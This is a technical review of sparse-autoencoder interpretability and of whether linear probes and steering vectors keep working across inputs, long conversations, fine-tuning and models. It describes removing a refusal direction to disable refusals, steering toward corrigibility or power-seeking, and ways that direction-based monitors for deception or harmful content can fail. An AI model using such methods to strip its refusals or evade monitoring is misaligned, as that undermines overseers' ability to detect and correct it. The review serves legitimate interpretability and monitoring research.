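Four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one. The point at 45 degrees needs two of them, each with a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, one points straight at it and needs a strength of 1. Averaged around the circle, perfect reconstruction takes a total strength of 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. A penalty on total strength therefore favours using more latents, each covering a smaller arc, although the total falls by less with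 each further division.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) saw this happen when they trained ReLU SAEs on a circle. The loss kept falling slowly until the circle had dozens of latents, each active on a small arc. Someone reading descriptions of these latents would find dozens of separate features and not learn that they form a circle.

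Latents that go to a common circle are not available for rarer features. To estimate the cost, Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If every feature were a single direction, N latents would find the N most common features. If features are curved and β is smaller than α, the number found grows only as

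N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found about 3 million features.

Other results in the same paper suggest that this outcome is less likely in practice. The circle had a fixed radius, but real features vary in intensity, as the GPT-2 circles do. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs gained nothing from having more than about two latents per dimension, one for each end of an axis. Heavy splitting should also produce many latents that point in almost the same direction, but they found few of these in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

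They estimate that α is between 0.5 and 0.7 from how quickly activation frequencies fall in these SAEs, with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on a logarithmic plot. But their formula makes the slope −(1+α), so those slopes would give a negative α, which the model does not cover.

### Splitting in a large language model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked for splitting in Llama 3.1 8B. In the ideal case, called capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the feature's subspace and is active for all its values. In shattering, different latents represent different parts of the curve and are rarely active together. Dilution is a mixture, in which many overlapping latents jointly represent the feature. Experiments on 48 artificial shapes produced all three, depending on how many latents could be active at once, and capture was best at about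 four.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama activations from 500 million tokens. For each known curved feature, such as colour or temperature, they picked the latents that best reconstructed it and added them one by one. The reconstruction stopped improving only after they had added many more latents than the feature had dimensions, which indicates dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents that activated every ten years and others that tracked the decade. These results fall between the two outcomes in the toy experiments, because real SAEs use more latents than a subspace needs but show no sign of one feature absorbing most of the dictionary.

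A researcher who suspects splitting has to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but latents on distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of activity. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. They fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bᵢsᵢ),

where bᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents attract or exclude each other. Latents for different arcs of one circle exclude each other, so a strongly negative J can also be a sign of a shared feature.

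This measure separated the latents for colours, days and temperature, which similarity of direction failed to do. The test was small, with only three latents per feature. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method also found a curved feature that nobody had been looking for, the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping after training as a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

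### Latents that are active too often

Some SAE latents violate the sparsity assumption by being active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are a side effect of SAE training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so dense latents seem to come from the model's activations.

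Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Because a latent's strength cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents to cover both halves of even a one-dimensional feature. Some pairs track position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair is closely related to the model's uncertainty about the next token. It makes sense for such features to be dense, since every token has a position and every prediction has some uncertainty.

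Other pairs seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such lines and used another language model to judge which side of the pair the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from elsewhere. These lines may work like registers that hold whatever topic is current. So a direction can be real and useful to the model even if no single description fits it in every context.

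### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, training it again from different random starting weights should produce the same latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%.

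| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Stability also depends on the size of the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that 91.8% of latents had a match in a second run when the dictionary had 512 latents, but only 54.5% did when it had 32,768.

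Removing the unstable latents damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. They also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable latents, and roughly the same ones in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs learn the same subspace but different directions within it. Results on an artificial dataset support this. Features with their own directions recurred in nearly every run, while features that shared a plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

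However, the shared subspace in GPT-2 has far more dimensions than a plane. Its effective rank is around 60% of the 768 available dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would have an overlap of about 0.6, so some agreement between runs would occur by chance.

Bhalla and colleagues explain seed dependence by curved features, since an SAE can divide the same curve in many equally good ways. This cannot explain the unstable latents for a simple circle, given the cosine threshold of 0.7 for counting a latent as recurring. If two runs each place eight evenly spaced latents around a circle, every latent is within 22.5 degrees of one in the other run, so their cosine is at least 0.92 and all of them would count as recurring. The explanation could still hold for features that spread over more dimensions, where neighbouring latents can be further apart.

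*From Plato to Aristotle* similarly predicts from theory that starting weights should affect single directions more than the subspaces they span. But subspaces do not always recur between runs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in a protein model, groups of latents related to functional motifs had an overlap of only 0.13 between runs, compared with 0.36 for similar groups related to amino acids. The study tried only one way of forming the groups.

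### SAEs built for other geometries

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the single encoding step with matching pursuit. The encoder picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. This method resembles the probe that decoded onion codes by removing one token at a time, and it can find features that a single dot product would miss.

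Matching pursuit SAEs are intended for hierarchies in which general and specific concepts have orthogonal directions. In a test with 11 general concepts and nine specific ones, ordinary SAEs merged specific concepts with their parent concepts, while matching pursuit recovered both levels unless the concepts within a level were too similar. In four image models, it also explained more variance with the same number of active latents. It is less clear whether language models have such hierarchies, because Golechha and colleagues found the same orthogonal pattern for categories of unrelated objects.

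Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE for concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and responds according to the distance from that point:

z = sparsemax(−λ × squared distances),

where λ here sets how sharply the response falls with distance. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every entry, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses that number so that the rest add up to 1. With squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 2 and λ = 1, the strengths are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE had latents with a perfect F1 on both kinds of cluster. But Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another. It is not obvious that prototypes would suit a language model, whose activations combine many features at once.

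A third assumption of SAEs is that the features of one token are independent of those of earlier tokens, since the objective adds up the losses of separate tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention to predict part of each activation from earlier ones and applies the sparsity constraint only to the remainder.

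On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. Its predicted part followed the slowly changing content of a text much more closely, with a CKA similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.35–0.37 for the SAEs. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the method grouped the words according to the correct reading, while an ordinary SAE followed the misleading one.

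Each of these designs does best on data with the structure it was built for. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no SAE is best for everything and that researchers should choose one to fit the geometry of the model. This is difficult when researchers are using the SAE to discover that geometry.

### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, search for subspaces instead of single directions. They start from the idea that many features are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous token can be "the" or "under" but not both. A network can represent such features in one small subspace with little interference, whereas features that often occur together need directions closer to orthogonal. They tested this in the toy model of superposition by giving it two groups of 20 features,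 with at most one feature per group present at a time. The trained model put the two groups in orthogonal subspaces.

Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), looks for such subspaces using activations alone:

1. Multiply every activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
2. Split the resulting coordinates into blocks. Each block is a candidate subspace.
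3. Within each block, find the distance from every activation to its nearest neighbour.
4. Adjust R to make the average of these distances, summed over the blocks, as small as possible.

Suppose the activation is (a, b), where a and b are independent random whole numbers from 0 to 9, and we have 50 random activations. If each number has its own block, a given activation has a 99% chance of sharing its value of a with another, so most nearest neighbours within a block are at distance zero. If we rotate the plane by 30 degrees, each block contains a mixture of a and b with 100 possible values. The chance of an exact match falls to 39%, and the average distance to the nearest neighbour rises. Minimising this distance therefore undoes the rotation. R must be orthogonal, or training could shrink every distance to zero.

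A more general explanation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Nearest neighbours are further apart when entropy is higher, so training roughly reduces the sum of the blocks' entropies. A rotation cannot change the entropy of the whole space. What falls is the difference,

H(block 1) + H(block 2) + … − H(whole space),

which is zero only if the blocks are independent. To choose the block sizes, Huang and Hahn start with small, equal blocks and merge any two that still share too much information during training.

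Researchers tested NDM on GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information whose approximate location earlier studies had established, such as the previous token or the position of a name. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. The published average for NDM is 0.71, above the 0.6 they consider satisfactory, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE latents. The results are more mixed when the five tests are averaged separately for each scoring method.

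| Method | Raw effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Principal components | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The SAE clusters do as well as NDM on the raw effect, so NDM's lead comes from the two adjusted scores. The adjustments are reasonable, because a large subspace naturally has a large effect. But Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings based on its results on these tests and gave every other method the block sizes that NDM had found, which probably favours NDM.

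For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict well-known facts. For example, they might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then ask the model for the field of his prize. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the false answer about 60% of the time and the true one otherwise. They then patched in activations from prompts where an invented name replaced Planck's. Replacing his name throughout the prompt prevents the model from using its stored knowledge about him, while replacing it only in the false statement makes it hard for the model to copy from that statement.

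One subspace, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, affected only recall, and patching it made the model repeat the false answer every time. Another, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar separation, but the comparison methods mostly did not produce one. NDM never uses the model's output to choose its subspaces, so it is less prone to the patching illusion than a search such as DAS.

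A single NDM block can hold a whole circle or helix. But the blocks are coarse. None had fewer than 32 dimensions, so the plane for the days of the week would share its block with many other things. Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the smaller blocks, and they note that their assumption of strict orthogonality may be wrong.

### Whether SAEs are still useful

An SAE could be useful even if its latents are not the model's own units. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression.

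Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task using validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the choices on new test data. They did this because picking the best result after the fact would have favored the SAEs. The SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered average performance. Including it also gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce or unevenly divided between classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did not help when labels were noisy, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. SAE probes improved as they used more latents, which fits the finding that SAEs dilute concepts, though most probes would benefit from more inputs.

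*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that such tests concern concepts the researcher can already name. It recommends SAEs for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model's answers. The measurement-uncertainty feature that Bhalla and colleagues found is a good example, and a linear probe could not have found it without labels.

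This defence is persuasive about what the negative results leave open, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs on tasks closer to discovery, such as finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, and simpler methods did about as well. A plausible description of a latent is also weak evidence of a discovery. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

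Recurrence across seeds did distinguish the two models, because few latents recurred in the random one. Checking for recurrence is therefore a useful test of a new finding, though it requires training several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

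## Whether probes and steering vectors carry over to new settings

Researchers fit a probe or steering vector to activations from one model on one set of texts, but usually want to use it on other texts or models. Someone who monitors a chatbot for deception can't label examples of every conversation it will have, and may want to keep the same monitor after the developer updates the model. The conditions a fixed direction must meet to keep working depend on whether the texts or the model changed.

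| Change | What a probe needs | What a steering vector needs |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The old boundary separates the new activations | The same displacement has the same effect from new starting points |
| Later point in a conversation | Earlier text does not carry activations across the boundary | Earlier text does not cancel or reverse the effect |
| Further training | The classes stay on the same sides under the new weights | Later layers still respond to the displacement as before |
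| Another model | A map from the new model's activations to the old model's | A map from the old model's displacements to the new model's |

Two separately trained models share no coordinates, so without such a map a direction from one has no meaning in the other.

### New inputs

Let f(h) be the score of the wanted answer minus the score of the unwanted one when the activation is h. Adding a small multiple α of a steering vector v changes this score by about

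α v · ∇f(h),

where the gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast f changes with each coordinate of h. Later layers are nonlinear, so the gradient varies with the input. If v = (1, 1), a prompt with gradient (1, 1) moves by 2α in the right direction, while one with gradient (1, −2) moves by α in the wrong direction.

According to *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026), Tan and colleagues (2024) and Braun and colleagues (2025) found that steering worked much better on some inputs than on others, and that for some concepts it had the opposite of the intended effect. An average can hide these failures. For example, a vector that raises the score by 2 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on three still has an average gain of 1.1. Braun and colleagues also found that the activation differences used to compute many steering vectors do not share a consistent direction.

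Raval and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They sorted its activations on prompts about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall vector, which was therefore a compromise between them.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in February 2026) provides the best evidence that directions work widely. The researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, kinds of expert, favourite places and personas. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* (2026) describes the procedure for one concept, "conspiracy theorist". The researchers trained an algorithm called a recursive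 feature machine to find the patterns that distinguish a model's activations on 100 prompts about conspiracies from its activations on 100 unrelated prompts. They then strengthened these patterns while the model answered other questions. When asked about a famous photograph of the Earth from space, the model replied like a conspiracy theorist.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that concept representations transferred between human languages and that researchers could combine several at once. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor.

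This is good evidence that linear steering works for more than a few concepts. But most of the 512 concepts are broad attitudes or voices that can affect almost any answer, so steering can succeed in many ways. Tan and colleagues used a harder test, which measures whether a model switches from one specified answer to another. Beaglehole and colleagues also trained their algorithm on the activations of each model they steered, so their results show that many models have usable directions, but not that a direction from one model works in another.

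### Later in a conversation

A conversation changes a model's activations without changing its weights. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a probe for factual answers survives this. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their measure is the margin

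Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)],

summed over the questions. Suppose the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other −2. The question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −4 and −1, it adds −3. Lowering both scores equally would leave the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means that the two answers have swapped places and not merely that the whole scale has drifted.

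In their simplest test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The probe then rated false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. It may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training set, with answers still labelled by whether they were actually true, and used the more robust probe that resulted.

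They then replayed two written conversations to the model. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its margin became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers followed much the same pattern:

| Questions | Before | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
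|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations follow the role it is playing. When it played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written had much less effect. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras undid part of the reversal. This would also explain why training on opposite day did not help, since a speaker who deliberately gives wrong answers still has a view of what is true, and a character who believes in chakras has a different one.

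The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction to activations just before the answer and used it to push the model toward "Yes". This worked without a preceding conversation and after the conversation about consciousness, but after the one about chakras it pushed the model toward "No". Success in one long context therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work in another.

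The study covers few conversations, and the main ones involve deliberate role-play or attempts to break the model's usual behaviour, so it does not show how often such reversals happen in ordinary use. Reversals may be stronger in larger models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed weaker reversals and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, though the smallest model may have been worse at following the conversation.

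### After further training

Further training can change the activation that a prompt produces. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with a public version trained further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning used to improve reasoning. Some methods assume that one direction separates reasoning from recall throughout such training. DiRL, for example, finds this direction before training and uses it as a fixed guide.

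Nabi compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions of similar length. In the original model, the difference between the two groups' average activations separated them with an AUC of 1.00, matching a probe that could use all 1,024 dimensions. Nabi then recalculated this direction in the GRPO model. The new direction also reached an AUC of 1.00, but its cosine with the original direction averaged only 0.45 over the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15.

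The direction had clearly moved, but this does not show that the old one stopped working, because Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from. Suppose the average activations of the two groups are eight standard deviations apart along the new direction, and the spread within each group is the same in every direction. Along a direction with a cosine of 0.45 to the new one, the averages are 3.6 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.995. With a cosine of 0.17, the AUC would be about 0.84. The old direction could therefore separate the groups almost perfectly in some layers and unreliably in others.

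Two methods can also find different directions in the same model. In the original model, the difference of averages and the weights of a trained probe had an average cosine of 0.85. Near layer 15 the cosine was only about 0.73, although both directions separated the groups almost perfectly there. Some of the change after GRPO may therefore occur because more than one direction separates the groups well. A monitor also needs a threshold, which AUC does not test. In the last layer, the activations for the same prompt before and after GRPO had an average cosine of only 0.49, so the old threshold could fail even if the old direction still ranked prompts correctly.

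It is also unclear whether the direction represents reasoning or mathematical vocabulary, because a classifier based only on which words each prompt contained reached an AUC of 0.99.

### From one model to another

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokeniser and training data have activations that a single affine map can connect:

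h_large ≈ A h_small + p.

They fitted A and p for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions, by running both models on the same ten million tokens of text. They then calculated steering vectors in the 2B model, mapped them to the 9B model and added them to its activations. For vectors that represent writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French, mapping from the strengths of SAE latents worked better than mapping from the 2B model's activations.

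Bello and colleagues ran a broader test on Tan and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks. On most of them, the large model's preferences under a mapped vector correlated strongly with its preferences under its own vector. This does not by itself show that the mapped vector works, because they calculated the correlation across questions at each steering strength. If the model's preferences already vary widely from question to question, the two sets of scores will correlate even when one of the vectors does nothing. They also report small squared errors between the two sets, which is better evidence, provided that steering had a large effect.

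Bello and colleagues map a steering vector v to Av + p, which is questionable because a steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant p cancels. Yao and colleagues give the correct rule, Av. For example, suppose activations have one dimension and the map is 2h + 3. Steering from 1 to 2 is a step of 1. The map takes these points to 5 and 7, a step of 2, but Av + p would give a step of 5. The successful transfers suggest that adding p did little harm in these models, but it could matter more in others.

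Their supporting evidence from SAEs is weaker. Bello and colleagues tried to reconstruct the small model's dictionary of 16,384 directions as a linear function of the large model's dictionary, and regarded an error of about 114 as low. If every direction has length one, as is common in SAEs, the dictionary has a length of √16,384 = 128. A regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would explain 3,584/16,384 of its squared length by chance, or about 22%, and leave an error of about 113. Two unrelated dictionaries would therefore fit about equally well, which is expected because separately trained SAEs list their latents in arbitrary order. The random matrices used for comparison gave much larger errors, but this could be only because their vectors were longer.

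All their transfers were between models of one family with a shared tokeniser. They report that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on nonlinear ones. The case for transfer within a family is reasonable, but it depends on the steering results. Whether an affine map works between families still has to be tested for each pair of models.

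### Refusal as a test case

Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and researchers have studied the direction behind this behaviour unusually closely. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated it as a difference in means:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

They used r in two ways, as Yao and colleagues point out. To induce refusal, they added r at its original length to the activation h, giving h + r. To prevent refusal, they scaled r to a unit vector r̂ and removed the activation's component along it, giving h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

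Suppose h = (5, 5) and r = (3, 4), so that r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Addition gives (8, 9) and removal gives (0.8, −0.6). Doubling the length of the estimate of r would change the result of addition to (11, 13) but would not change the result of removal. Addition therefore tests a displacement of a particular size, whereas removal tests only the line along which r lies. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues took the results together as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues object that this conclusion is stronger than either test supports.

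Both tests can succeed even if refusal has several directions, so a researcher could reasonably but wrongly infer that it has only one. Suppose half of all harmful requests move the activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the other half move it to (0, 2), and the model refuses if either coordinate exceeds 1.5. The difference in means is (1, 1). Removing this direction turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) and (0, 2) into (−1, 1), so the model refuses neither kind of request. Adding twice the difference to a harmless request gives (2, 2), so the model refuses it.

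*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes several refusal directions and cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a set of basic directions with nonnegative coefficients. It includes the directions between them but not their opposites, so it is not a subspace.

When we sample directions to test a cone, the sampling method can favour some directions over others. For example, if we mix (1, 0) and (0, 1) in random proportions and scale the results to length one, we get directions near the edges twice as often as those in the middle. According to Yao and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues avoided this bias by sampling directions directly. They also scaled their optimised directions to the length of the difference in means, so that the added vectors were of comparable size.

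The difference in means can still be useful despite the cones, and it can carry over to another model. Bello and colleagues used 128 ordinary and 128 harmful instructions to calculate a vector pointing away from refusal, then mapped it between the two sizes of Gemma. In both directions, the mapped vector weakened refusal about as well as one calculated in the receiving model. The test used only 15 responses at each steering strength. The scores also measure refusal only indirectly, because GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was harmless. It had given unreliable verdicts when asked whether the model had refused.

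Beaglehole and colleagues also weakened refusal and obtained instructions for robbing a bank and using cocaine. One effective direction is enough to disable refusal, but monitoring is harder because a monitor must also detect the cases that its direction misses. In the example with two directions, a probe along (1, 0) outputs 0 for every harmful request of the second type.

### Steering along a curve

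If activations lie on a curve, a fixed displacement can move them off it. Take a curve of points (t, t²). Increasing t by 1 requires a step of (1, 1) from t = 0 but a step of (1, 7) from t = 3. Raval and colleagues' method, Curveball, tries to adapt the step to the starting point:

1. It collects activations for two contrasting behaviours and applies kernel PCA, which finds principal components among products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves.
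2. It finds the straight step between the two groups' averages in this new space.
3. While the model writes, it maps each activation into the new space, takes the step there and converts the result back approximately.
4. It adds back whatever part of the original activation the new space could not represent.

The method replaces the dot products in ordinary PCA with (x · y + γ)^p, where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. This is equivalent to running PCA in a new space whose coordinates include products of the original activation coordinates. A straight step in the new space usually becomes a curved one among the activations. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary PCA.

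Raval and colleagues compared this with difference-in-means steering on two small models. For behaviours, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For traits, it gives the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model assigned.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
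|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

The curved method did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 5, with one tie, so the claim that it "consistently outperforms" straight steering is too strong. It did better in 7 of the 8 comparisons on multiple-choice behaviours but only 3 of the 8 on traits in free text. The straight method hardly affected the multiple-choice answers of Phi-3.5-mini, which makes it a weak baseline there. A steering strength of 1 also means different things in the two spaces, so part of the gap could come from the range of strengths tested.

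The argument that curvature explains the gains also has a problem, because its measure of curvature is affected by scale. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress activations into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They treated ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat geometry, but the two distances are in different units. If the decoder multiplied every coordinate by 5, the surface would be flat and the ratio would be 5.

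The size of the curved step is a more promising guide to which method will work better. In Llama-3.2-1B, the steps for self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking tended to be longer when an activation was further from its counterpart in the other group, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. The curved method outperformed the straight one on all three. For the other five targets, the correlation was close to zero or negative, and the straight method did better on four. Raval and colleagues suggest checking this correlation before choosing a method, though eight targets are too few to show that the check is reliable.

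Other methods follow a learned surface in reasoning models or the gradient of a nonlinear classifier. Curved interventions are easiest to justify when researchers already know the shape, as with the circle of weekdays. For other behaviours, straight steering is a sensible first choice because it needs less data and computation. By contrast, Raval and colleagues used 8,000 to 10,000 generated conversations per target, and their method must convert an activation back and forth for every new token.

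### Monitors built on one direction

Beaglehole and colleagues found that classifiers built on a model's internal concept representations detected hallucinations and toxic content more accurately than models that judged the output directly. But a probe that passes such a test can still fail later if the inputs change, if it never measured the intended property, or if the property does not lie along one direction. These failures can look the same to the person running the monitor, but they need different remedies.

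When a linear probe fails in a new setting, a useful first step is to train a new one on labelled examples from that setting. If the new probe works, the information is still linearly readable, but the old direction or threshold no longer fits. The remedy is to train on a wider range of inputs, including long conversations, and to test the monitor again after every update to the model. Nabi suggests re-estimating directions while training continues. But training on examples of one change may not protect against another, since training on opposite-day examples did not prevent the reversals in role-play.

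A probe can still detect the wrong property after this kind of retraining. If a probe for truth has learned to detect what the current speaker would assert, training it on more ordinary questions will not correct it, because the two properties nearly always coincide in them. The developer needs examples in which they differ, such as conversations where the model plays a character with false beliefs, labeled by the property that matters. Which property matters depends on what the probe is for. A monitor for false medical advice must catch a character's sincere mistakes, which a monitor for dishonesty might reasonably ignore.

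If new linear probes keep failing, the feature may not lie along a single direction. A cone requires several directions, and a circle requires a probe that reads a plane. A small nonlinear classifier can show whether the information is present at all. Its success would not prove that the geometry is curved, because a linear probe can also fail when the labels are wrong, as happened with the Othello network. Other definitions of the feature are therefore worth trying before a more complicated probe. Sometimes changing the probe will not help, as with the LSTMs whose number embeddings had periodic patterns but no linearly readable remainders.

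A monitor that reads only the model's output avoids one of these problems, because it doesn't depend on internal representations that retraining can change. Even if it is less accurate overall, it can be used to check the probe. If the two start to disagree more often after an update or late in long conversations, those are the cases to label first.
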